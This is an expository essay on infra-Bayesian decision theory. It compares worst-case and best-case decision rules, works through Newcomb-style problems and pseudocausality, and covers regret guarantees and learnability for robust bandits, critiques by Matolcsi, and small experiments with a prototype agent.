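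A formula that contains a maximum can still describe an agent that assumes the worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which restates part of the theory, measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. The worst case is then the highest expected loss over the set, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes this loss.

Theorems about choice do not carry over from the worst case to the best case, because the agent wants high utility whichever case it assumes. Reversing every sign in maximin turns "choose the act whose lowest value is highest" into "choose the act whose highest value is lowest". Maximax instead chooses the act whose highest value is highest.

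One casualty is the saddle point. A maximin agent pulls the value up while the choice of distribution pulls it down, and the minimax theorem says that these forces balance if the agent can randomise. Under maximax they pull the same way. The equation

max over a of [ max over P of EU(a, P) ] = max over P of [ max over a of EU(a, P) ]

holds trivially, with or without a coin, as if a single planner chose both the act and the distribution.

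Randomising also stops helping. If a mixed act m gives each act a the probability m(a), its best-case value is at most the weighted average of the best-case values of the acts it mixes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The fair toss between bets on and against E, which helped the maximin agent, is worth only 5 to a maximax agent, who values each bet alone at 10.

### Newcomb's problem

Shah's suggestion also has to cover problems in which the environment predicts what the agent will do. Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism basically solves these. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised but never published. In *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, Benford (2009) recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is.

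A predictor that is never wrong sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1. The other is opaque and holds 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing").

| Act | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the agent's credal set contains every distribution over the two possible predictions. One-boxing then yields 0 at worst and 10 at best, while two-boxing yields 1 at worst and 11 at best. The worst-case and best-case agents therefore both take both boxes, and both get 1 because the predictor foresaw this. The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also lead to two-boxing, because it yields 1 more than one-boxing under either prediction.

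An expected-value agent also two-boxes if it gives the columns the same probabilities whatever it does, as *causal decision theory* recommends, so the top-level rule is not the problem. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent conditions on its own act, so it compares 10 with 1 and one-boxes. An agent with a credal set needs some other way to represent the link between its act and the prediction.

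### Infinite rewards for wrong predictions

In *Belief functions and decision theory*, Appel and Kosoy write down one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. They add an observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. The agent reaches Nirvana if it acts against the prediction. An agent that assumes the worst never relies on infinite reward, so it disregards every case in which the prediction is wrong.

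The mirror image assigns minus infinity to a wrong prediction and has the agent assume the best. The possible combinations are:

| Value of a wrong prediction | Case assumed | One-box | Two-box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff in the boxes | Worst | 0 | 1 | Two-box |
| The payoff in the boxes | Best | 10 | 11 | Two-box |
| Plus infinity | Worst | 10 | 1 | One-box |
| Minus infinity | Best | 10 | 1 | One-box |
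| Minus infinity | Worst | −∞ | −∞ | Indifferent |
| Plus infinity | Best | ∞ | ∞ | Indifferent |

Shah asked Kosoy whether an agent that assumes the best case would still one-box if a wrong prediction were worth minus infinity, and Kosoy agreed that it would. Appel warned against using minus infinity because he thought Shah meant an agent that still assumes the worst. That agent would expect the predictor to be wrong whatever it did, so all its policies would be worth minus infinity and all would be optimal. Shah clarified that he meant to change both the decision rule and the sign of the infinity. An agent that assumes the best never expects a wrong prediction, because any other outcome is better than minus infinity.

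Nirvana's reward has to be infinite because the agent may rarely get the chance to contradict a wrong prediction. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 10, while under a wrong one the agent gets that chance one time in a thousand and otherwise gets nothing. If Nirvana is worth less than 10,000, the wrong prediction is still the worst case. Rarer chances need larger rewards, so no finite reward is enough for every problem.

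The two versions agree on Newcomb's problem because each act is consistent with only one prediction, so its worst case is also its best case. If the agent doesn't know something else as well, the rules disagree again. Suppose it doesn't know whether the predictor has any money to put in the opaque box. One-boxing is then worth 0 or 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, so the worst-case agent takes both boxes and the best-case agent takes one.

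### Does the trick contribute anything?

One critic objected that the modeller decides which cases the agent should ignore and gives them infinite utility so that it does, when it would be simpler to delete them. On this view, the agent's answer only reflects the modeller's assumptions, and the infinite reward would be informative only if it arose naturally from the problem. The best-case version supports the objection for a single game, because the agent one-boxes under both the worst-case and best-case rules once the wrong predictions are removed.

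Kosoy replied that the infinite reward is not essential. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a history zero probability when the agent acts against the prediction, so the total falls below 1. The missing part represents the probability of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to the expected loss, so a worst-case agent, which looks for the highest loss, disregards it. A commenter observed that this is a best-case interpretation of missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter did the opposite in their reading of AIXI, assigning the missing probability to the worst continuation.

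Kosoy thought it more important that the critic had left out learning. Causal and evidential decision theory assume that the agent already knows how its world works, but a learning agent has to find out. An ordinary reinforcement learner can do this in a repeated Newcomb's problem, where it sees that one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 1. According to Kosoy, such learners fail to reach the best possible reward in some repeated games with a predictor, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it whenever the game meets a condition called *pseudocausality*. She added that this result sets a standard for algorithms but doesn't provide an algorithm that meets it.

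This is a good reply, but it changes what we can conclude from the examples. *Belief functions and decision theory* concedes that its survey of decision problems is "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the right hypothesis at the start. Evidence for the worst-case rule would have to come from what it does for an agent that starts without the right hypothesis, so one-boxing in a single game doesn't count.

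### When the agent can see into both boxes

The trick can fail even with the right hypothesis. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so finds the large box full and gets 10, while an agent that would two-box on seeing it full finds it empty and gets at most 1.

The policy of two-boxing if the large box is empty and one-boxing if it is full earns 10. But if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to two-box in either case, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would have done with a full box, which it never sees, so the agent never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. The policy's worst case is therefore 1, the same as for always two-boxing, and a worst-case agent is indifferent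 between the two policies.

Pseudocausality excludes such problems. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that, whenever everything that can actually happen under another policy is consistent with the optimal policy's choices, the other policy is optimal too. Here, always two-boxing leads to an empty box from which the agent takes both. The better policy makes the same choice at an empty box, yet always two-boxing is not optimal. (Always one-boxing, the other optimal policy, fails the test against the policy of one-boxing only if the box is empty.)

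The best-case agent solves this problem but fails on its twin, in which the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. Working through the four possible predictions for each policy gives these values, with plus infinity for contradictions in the worst-case columns and minus infinity in the best-case ones:

| Policy | Full-box version: actual | Worst case | Best case | Empty-box version: actual | Worst case | Best case |
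|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-box if empty, two-box if full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Two-box if empty, one-box if full | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

In the full-box version, both of the best-case agent's favourite policies actually earn 10. In the empty-box version, the worst-case agent finds the one policy that earns 11, but the best-case agent rates always two-boxing just as highly. It assumes that the predictor will wrongly expect it to one-box at an empty box and will therefore fill the box. The agent would then never see an empty box, so nothing would expose the mistake. In fact the predictor makes no mistake, and always two-boxing earns 1.

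So pseudocausality is a condition for worst-case agents, which go wrong when they can't rule out an unfavourable false prediction. Best-case agents need a corresponding condition for favourable false predictions. Neither rule is better overall on these problems.

Adding a little noise fixes both failures. In the full-box version, if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent wrongly expected to two-box has some chance of proving the prediction false and getting infinite reward. Any such chance is enough to rule out the false prediction as the worst case. In the version with vanishing probabilities, the game must also be repeated. If the chance of exposure is ε per game, a false prediction remains unexposed through n games with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.99 after one game but less than 0.01 after 500, so the false prediction eventually stops being the worst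 case. *Belief functions and decision theory* also describes a fix without noise, which assigns exposure an infinitesimal probability.

Kosoy leans towards thinking that nobody should expect an agent to solve the noiseless full-box version. If an agent's hypothesis implies that it will never see a full box, and it then sees one, it should drop the hypothesis instead of carrying out a plan based on it. The critic expected more of learning agents, and Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably exists, though she did not offer one. The best-case agent's success in the table does not refute her view, because that agent had the right hypothesis from the start and did not have to learn it.

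### What a best-case value promises

In every row of the table, the actual reward lies between the worst-case and best-case values. The same is true of an act's expected utility whenever the credal set contains the true distribution. A worst-case agent therefore maximises a lower bound on its expected reward, while a best-case agent maximises an upper bound. Kosoy's main objection to the best case is that it doesn't provide the lower bound that the theory's guarantees for learning agents require.

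Suppose an agent chooses between Safe and Gamble 1,000 times, and the environment may use P1 or P2 afresh each time. A best-case agent always chooses Gamble. If the environment always uses P1, the agent earns nothing, when Safe would have earned it 4,000. Nor does its experience correct it, because a hypothesis that allows either distribution in every round is consistent with any number of disappointments. (Optimism does less harm about questions that experience can settle, and some learning algorithms use it to decide what to explore.)

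Ignorance also makes a best-case agent more hopeful. Adding distributions to its credal set can raise an act's best-case value but never lower it. An agent that knew nothing would value every act at the highest payoff it could bring.

### Optimists and pessimists in games

Assuming the best is more reasonable when the outcome depends on someone who wants what the agent wants. Suppose two players each choose between a safe action and a joint venture, without knowing what the other will do. The safe action is worth 4 whatever the other player does. The venture is worth 10 to each player if both join, and 0 to a player who joins alone. Two maximin players choose the safe action and get 4 each, while two maximax players join and get 10 each, but a maximax player paired with a maximin player gets 0.

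*Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance* (Guarino and Ziegler, 2022) analyses optimistic and pessimistic players. Each player believes that the others' actions lie in some set, but assigns them no probabilities. An optimist scores each of its own actions by the most favourable response in the set, and a pessimist by the least favourable. These rules are the outcome versions of maximax and maximin, which are the limits of extreme risk seeking and extreme risk aversion respectively.

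An optimist always chooses a best reply to some single action of the others, the one it hopes for, but a pessimist might not choose a best reply to any action. For example, if an opponent decides whether E occurs, a pessimist with no coin to flip still prefers the certain 4 to either bet, even though the 4 is not the best reply to anything the opponent might do.

Optimists are easier to predict than pessimists when all the players have the same outlook, all believe this of each other, all believe that they believe it, and so on. Guarino and Ziegler prove that any action optimists might choose under these conditions is also one that pessimists might choose, but the reverse doesn't always hold. In their main example, where each player has three actions, optimism leaves one possible action for each player, while pessimism leaves all three for one player and two for the other.

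Optimists can be predictable and still do badly. In the joint venture, both actions remain possible under common belief in optimism, because an optimist who is certain that the other will play safe also plays safe. Optimism favours joining only if the player still thinks that the other might join. It can also prevent coordination when the players' interests differ slightly. Two friends may want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts. If they are optimists and have no idea what the other will do, each will go to their own favourite and they will spend the evening apart.

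## What does the worst-case rule guarantee to a learning agent, and what does it cost?

Kosoy's main argument for the worst-case rule, given in reply to Shah, is that it can guarantee a learning agent a minimum average reward in the long run. The agent's class of hypotheses must be *learnable*, meaning that some way of acting gets, whichever hypothesis is true, nearly as much reward per round in the long run as an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start could guarantee. If the environment then satisfies one of the agent's partial hypotheses, the agent's average reward is at least that hypothesis's maximin value. This holds for any behavior the hypothesis allows, and the agent never has to work out which behavior the environment is following.

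### Several true hypotheses at once

Appel and Kosoy make this precise by measuring learning regret in the least favourable environment that a hypothesis allows. If V(h) is the maximin value of one round under hypothesis h, then over T rounds

regret(h, T) = max over θ consistent with h of { T × V(h) − E[total reward in θ] }.

Here θ is a complete environment, which fixes a distribution over outcomes for every act after every possible history. θ is consistent with h if h allows all of those distributions. The distribution for a given act can change from one time to the next, and it can depend on what the agent did earlier.

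Several partial hypotheses can be true of the same environment. If the learner's regret is at most R on every hypothesis in its class, then its expected total reward is at least T × V(h) − R for every true hypothesis h in the class. The learner can therefore expect at least the highest total reward that any of these true hypotheses guarantees, minus R.

The earlier example offered even-odds bets of 1 unit that an odd bit will be 1. Under the hypothesis "unknown", which allows anything and so is always true, an agent can guarantee 0 by not betting. Under a second hypothesis, that each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 60 per cent whatever came before, it can guarantee an expected gain of 0.2 per bet. If the second hypothesis is true, a learner whose regret on both hypotheses is at most 300 must expect to win at least 1,700 over 10,000 bets. If only "unknown" is true, the learner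 expects to lose at most 300.

So the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis but not across them. If it took the worst case across the two hypotheses, it would never bet, because together they allow exactly what "unknown" allows.

### What an average would lose

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), host Daniel Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over its credal set instead of taking the worst case. Kosoy answered that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting and its need for realizability. In an earlier AXRP interview, she had said that an agent whose hypotheses are all distributions simple enough for it to compute is falsely certain that the world is that simple. Some Bayesian guarantees still hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern, but Kosoy thinks the real world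 does nothing interesting once it has settled.

David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of a learner that fails when its environment is outside its hypothesis class. An agent has two actions, and one always incurs a greater loss than the other. All its hypotheses say that each action's observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. One possible policy takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on) and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis in the class the pattern soon breaks, so the policy takes the worse action fewer than 2.2 times on average. The policy is therefore an excellent learner by the usual standard, even though it would take the worse action forever in an environment where the observations really do alternate.

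Matolcsi admits that a sensible Bayesian agent would not adopt this policy, and there is evidence that an ideal one does better than Kosoy's argument suggests. He cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor with a Solomonoff prior. If all the even bits of a sequence are the same, the predictor comes to expect this with near certainty, even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could produce. It learns this regularity even though it has no hypotheses about only part of the sequence. But the predictor is uncomputable, and the three left open what happens if the even bits only tend towards one value. Matolcsi was also unsure whether the result extends from predicting to acting, where the hope of a large future reward can keep an agent following a bad course of action.

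### Learning against an adversary

Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable under any rule. In Matolcsi's example, the agent's first move sends it permanently to "Heaven", the best possible outcome, or to "Hell", the worst. Under one hypothesis, action A leads to Heaven and action B to Hell, and under the other the reverse is true. No policy does well under both. Neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what to do when the environment may contain such *traps*, so the guarantee covers only agents that can recover from their experiments. Kosoy has proved learnability for environments with finitely many hidden states if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

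The simplest learnable problems are *bandits*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, the agent picks an arm and collects a reward, and no state carries over to the next round. The repeated game in the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism is a *robust* bandit, in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution from the arm's credal set.

If there are only a few arms, the agent can play whichever has the highest average reward so far and test the others less and less often. Let x be the arm with the highest worst-case expected reward, V. The adversary can't keep the average reward of x below V in the long run, because every distribution it may choose for x has an expected reward of at least V. When the agent isn't testing, it plays x or an arm with at least as high an average. The adversary can make another arm give high rewards for a while and then low ones,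 but the agent leaves that arm once its average falls below that of x. The agent's average reward therefore ends up at V or higher.

This learner never computes a worst case. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, robust bandits reduce to *adversarial bandits*, an older problem for which a standard algorithm achieves low regret. For small problems, then, Kosoy's argument supports the maximin value as a standard for judging learners, but an agent can meet that standard without using maximin to choose its acts. But when there are too many arms to try, the agent must use its hypotheses to infer from some arms what others guarantee, which requires calculating worst cases.

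### How fast the agent can learn

In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied bandits of this larger kind. She gave an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to √T for certain classes of hypotheses, which are loosely analogous to bandits whose expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features. Ignoring constants, the total regret is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

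Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning in episodes. There, an "arm" is a whole policy for an episode, and the outcome is everything that happens during it. For episodes of length H with S states and A actions, their bound on regret over T episodes is roughly H√(S³AT). For large T, this improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3). They also characterised which classes an agent can learn at a power-law rate, meaning that its regret stays below T raised to some power less than 1.

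Their analysis measures how well one hypothesis can imitate another, and this measure is not symmetric. The distance from credal set A to credal set B is

D(A → B) = max over P in A of [ min over Q in B of D(P, Q) ].

The distance from A to B is zero when B contains all of A. In the betting example, the distance from "at least 60 per cent" to "unknown" is zero, because "unknown" can produce anything that the narrower hypothesis can. The distance in the other direction is positive. No data will ever refute "unknown", but the agent only has to find out whether "at least 60 per cent" is false, because that hypothesis guarantees more.

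The algorithm makes its forecasts with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a trader whose wealth grows when its forecasts fit the outcomes better than the market's do. One additional trader gains wealth whenever the reward is lower than the market's forecast, which stops the reward forecasts from staying too high. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in the episodic case.

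### Optimism about the hypothesis

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome, and the adversary may choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations.

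The agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible. For each arm, it finds the worst reward among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, then plays the arm whose worst reward is highest. The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many of the adversary's real options, so the agent overestimates what each arm guarantees. This makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though it assumes the worst outcome that hypothesis allows.

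If the arm does as well as the agent's optimistic estimate, the agent loses nothing. If it does worse, the average outcome must lie outside the ellipsoid, and the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically. The agent may never discover options that the adversary doesn't use, but those options don't harm it.

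In the simplest version, the agent plays each chosen arm for a block of n rounds. A block that leads to an enlargement may cost about n, but there are few of these. Any other block costs about √n, because that is how far chance can shift the total, and there are up to T/n of them. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is about

n + T/√n,

which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then about T^(2/3) itself. The better version, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found from the authors' notes, ends a block as soon as the average outcome has strayed far enough from the ellipsoid. This lowers the regret to about √T. No learner can improve on that except by logarithmic factors, since ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have the same lower limit.

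Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In each of these cases, finding the maximin arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where that step is easy but learning is still hard.

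The case for partial hypotheses began with agents too small to describe their environment in full. These results complicate that case, because a small agent may be unable to work out what a partial hypothesis guarantees, even when the hypothesis is short and true. Bayesian agents have a similar difficulty, because finding the best policy for a given prior is usually intractable.

### A modest benchmark

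Learning regret compares what the agent earned with what it could have guaranteed, which may be much less than what it could have earned. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that the environment can use either P1 or P2 in each round. It chooses Safe 1,000 times and earns 4,000, so its learning regret is zero. If the environment used P2 every time, choosing Gamble every time would have earned 10,000.

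The usual benchmark in adversarial learning is the best single act in hindsight, which is 10,000 here. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because it is too hard to match when decisions have several steps. They cite a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. This result does not apply to the maximin benchmark.

Kosoy and Pathak also compare robust bandits with *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. In the bandit version, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a large finite class is hopeless, and impossibility results for infinite classes are easy to prove. In reinforcement learning, the amount of data needed is usually prohibitive. Robust bandits instead assume that some partial hypothesis is true, and they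 aim for a less ambitious target.

An agent can recover much of the lost reward by adding hypotheses to its class. If the class also includes "P2 every time", which has a value of 10 per round, an agent with low regret on that hypothesis must earn nearly 10,000 when the environment always uses P2. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the best true hypothesis in the class, and it is often worthless when the only true one is "anything can happen".

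### Can every guarantee be a worst case?

Kosoy has also claimed, citing a theorem that she had not yet published, that almost any performance guarantee can be put in maximin form. A basic version of the claim is easy to check. Suppose a policy guarantees an expected reward of at least g(θ) in each environment θ, and let G be the largest of these amounts. The guarantee holds exactly when

min over θ of { E[reward in θ] + G − g(θ) } ≥ G.

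Each expression in braces is an expected reward plus a nonnegative constant, which is the form of value that an a-measure gives. So the guarantee is about a worst case over a-measures.

This flexibility also covers minimax regret, which weakens the claim as a defence of maximin. In the table of Safe, Hedge and Gamble, the best available values are 4 under P1 and 10 under P2, so G is 10 and the constants are 6 and 0. Adding 6 to each value under P1 gives Safe 10 and 4, Hedge 9 and 8, and Gamble 6 and 10. The worst cases are now 4, 8 and 6, so maximin picks Hedge, as minimax regret did. The translation shows that a theory built on a-measures can express many different goals, but an agent still needs some other reason to aim for one guarantee instead of another.

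### Strokes and meteors

A common objection to worst-case planning is that the worst case is often absurd. One reader of the original posts pointed out that, in the worst case, he would die of a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he didn't choose his policies by how they performed in that event. He added that an agent whose hypothesis class is incomplete doesn't know the true worst case.

Kosoy replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things that it can neither know nor learn. This answers the first part of the objection if the agent has such a hypothesis and enough evidence for it. The second part is correct, but it is a weaker objection than it seems, because the guarantee requires only that one of the agent's hypotheses is true,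 not that the agent has considered every possible disaster. If none of its informative hypotheses is true, the agent has no useful guarantee.

Another commenter raised a harder case, in which the agent is playing a bandit while a meteor may be about to hit the building. Appel answered that if the agent gives 95 per cent probability to the game continuing normally and 5 per cent to "anything could happen", the second hypothesis won't affect its choice. Under that hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to the value of every act.

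The commenter replied that some acts, such as a tearful goodbye, keep their value even then. Suppose playing on is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye is worth 1 either way. An agent that can't assign any probability to the meteor compares the worst cases, 0 and 1, and says goodbye. Appel accepted this. But an agent that gives the dangerous hypothesis a weight of 5 per cent values playing on at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and saying goodbye at 1, so it plays on. It would change its behaviour because of the meteor only if doing so gave up little value, as with a quick call to its parents.

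So the worst-case rule gives reasonable answers about strokes and meteors as long as the agent treats the danger as a separate hypothesis and gives it a sensible weight. An ordinary prior settles much of what a critic expects the rule to get wrong.

### Wasted luck

Matolcsi accepts the theorems but calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", mainly because a regret bound limits only the total shortfall. If the environment is more favorable than the true hypothesis requires, the agent can lose the difference through obvious mistakes and still satisfy the bound.

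Suppose, for example, that the agent loses 1 when it observes a 1, nothing when it observes a 0, and an extra 0.1 when it takes the worse action. Under the hypothesis that any observation is possible, the agent can guarantee only that it loses at most 1 per round. On the alternating sequence, a policy that always takes the worse action loses 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per round on average. This is less than 1, so the policy has no regret on that hypothesis, even though it takes the worse action in every round.

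More informative hypotheses can rule out some of this waste. Matolcsi considers a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position, meaning a position not divisible by any square number except 1. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free, so the wasteful version of the policy loses about 0.71 per round. If the agent also has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the other bits can be anything, a good learner must do better. This hypothesis is true of the sequence and leaves two thirds of positions open, so it guarantees a loss of at most about 0.67 per round. The wasteful policy loses more than that and no longer counts as a good learner. The agent is protected by a hypothesis that describes the sequence only roughly, which a Bayesian class of exact hypotheses would not provide in the same way.

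But this protection depends on having a hypothesis that explains most of the good luck. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains this much good luck, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. Matolcsi asks over what period the agent should take the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis class may stop being learnable. For instance, one hypothesis could be that the stove will burn the agent for half its life and turn things to gold after that, and the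 agent could test this only by spending half its life touching stoves.

Kosoy answered that a natural learning algorithm follows the best policy for some hypothesis that is still plausible, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. She also defended some of that exploration, since people who played with chemicals must once have looked foolish too. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it was odd for the weather to undo what the agent had learned.

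Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid such behaviour. One version required the agent to converge on a policy that stays optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. She withdrew it because a vague hypothesis and a more precise one can both be true even when no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out a hidden benefit.

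Matolcsi's criticism of the theorem is a good one, but it doesn't show that a maximin agent would behave so strangely. An agent can follow many foolish policies and still meet a guaranteed minimum total reward, and the classical theory provides no such minimum when the true environment lies outside the agent's class of hypotheses. Matolcsi himself thinks infra-Bayesianism is an improvement on the classical theory here. It is still unknown whether a class of hypotheses can be small enough for an agent to use and detailed enough to give useful guarantees in the real world. Kosoy expects that such a class exists, partly because simple deep learning algorithms already do well across many domains.

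### Experiments with a working agent

Aryal and colleagues tested their prototype agent on several small problems. They first gave it a single a-measure containing the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and ran both agents on four ordinary two-armed bandits. The two behaved identically, as they should when the prototype has no Knightian uncertainty.

In the next test, each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 could change every round in an unknown way. This probability stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, its average reward per round is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 lower than the first arm's, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can average 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 less than the second arm.

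This result shows little advantage over maximizing expected value. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. Under that prior, the two arms are worth 0.5 and 0.6. Both arms also have their worst case at the same corner, so a Bayesian agent certain of that corner would match the maximin agent too. The infra-Bayesian agent's real advantage is that it can use the intervals directly, without anyone having to choose a prior.

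They also ran Newcomb's problem with boxes worth 1 and 10 and an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing has an expected value of 10α and two-boxing has 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no credal set over which to take a worst case.

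The most informative experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must find out which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of paying −1,000. In a safe world, it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more often, but no prior over whether the world was safe or risky, and it took the worst case over those two possibilities. The Bayesian agents had priors over both questions. "Greedy" agents always chose the arm with the highest expected value, while agents using Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and chose the best arm under that hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world, which is a stricter benchmark than the one in learning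 regret.

| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
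| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Such a pull is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. So in risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it. It did the same in safe worlds, so it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and lost 0.4 each time.

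The worst-case rule thus protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and the protection reduced its reward when the world was safe. The test was also an easy one, because the Bayesian that failed had given a risky world a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent. If r is the probability of a risky world, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10r, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 whenever r is above 4 per cent. A greedy Bayesian that started with r at one half would therefore also avoid the higher-reward arm, and should get much the same results as the infra-Bayesian agent in both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues do not report that comparison.

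The experiment also does not test Kosoy's guarantee, because the agent took the worst case across "safe" and "risky" instead of treating them as two hypotheses to learn about. To have low learning regret on each, it would have to find out which was true and earn nearly 0.7 per round in safe worlds. It can't do this in 100 rounds without a large expected loss. Even 100 pulls of the trapped arm, with an expected loss of 960, would leave a 37 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe. Over a million rounds, testing is worthwhile. An agent that made 500 test pulls would lose at most about 4,800 in expectation and reduce that chance to less than 1 per cent, while one that always avoided the better arm in a safe world would lose 400,000.

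## Which other rules can a learning agent follow?

Kosoy's guarantee applies only to classes of hypotheses that are learnable under maximin. She has also asked which other top-level rules make such classes learnable. If a rule does not, the agent may remain well short of what the rule counts as optimal, even with unlimited experience.

### Kosoy's test

The test concerns an agent that acts forever and discounts the future. Its patience is a number γ between 0 and 1, and it gives step n a weight of (1 − γ)γⁿ, which makes the weights sum to 1. The weighted average step is 99 if γ is 0.99 and 999 if γ is 0.999, so a more patient agent has more time to learn before most of the total weight has passed.

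Pick a step at random with these weights and record the k actions and observations that begin there. A policy π and a complete environment together give a probability distribution over such short stretches of experience. A partial hypothesis h allows many environments, so it gives a credal set over stretches, C_γ(h, π). In Kosoy's test, a decision rule is any continuous function D that turns credal sets of this kind into numbers, and the best policy under h is the one with the highest value of D(C_γ(h, π)). If the reward r depends on one action and one observation, maximin is the rule with k = 1 and

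D(C) = min { E_P[r] : P in C }.

A class H of hypotheses is learnable under D if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each level of patience, such that for every h in H,

[ max over π of D(C_γ(h, π)) ] − D(C_γ(h, π_γ)) → 0 as γ → 1.

The first term is the score of an agent that knew h from the start. The policy π_γ can depend on γ but not on h, because the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

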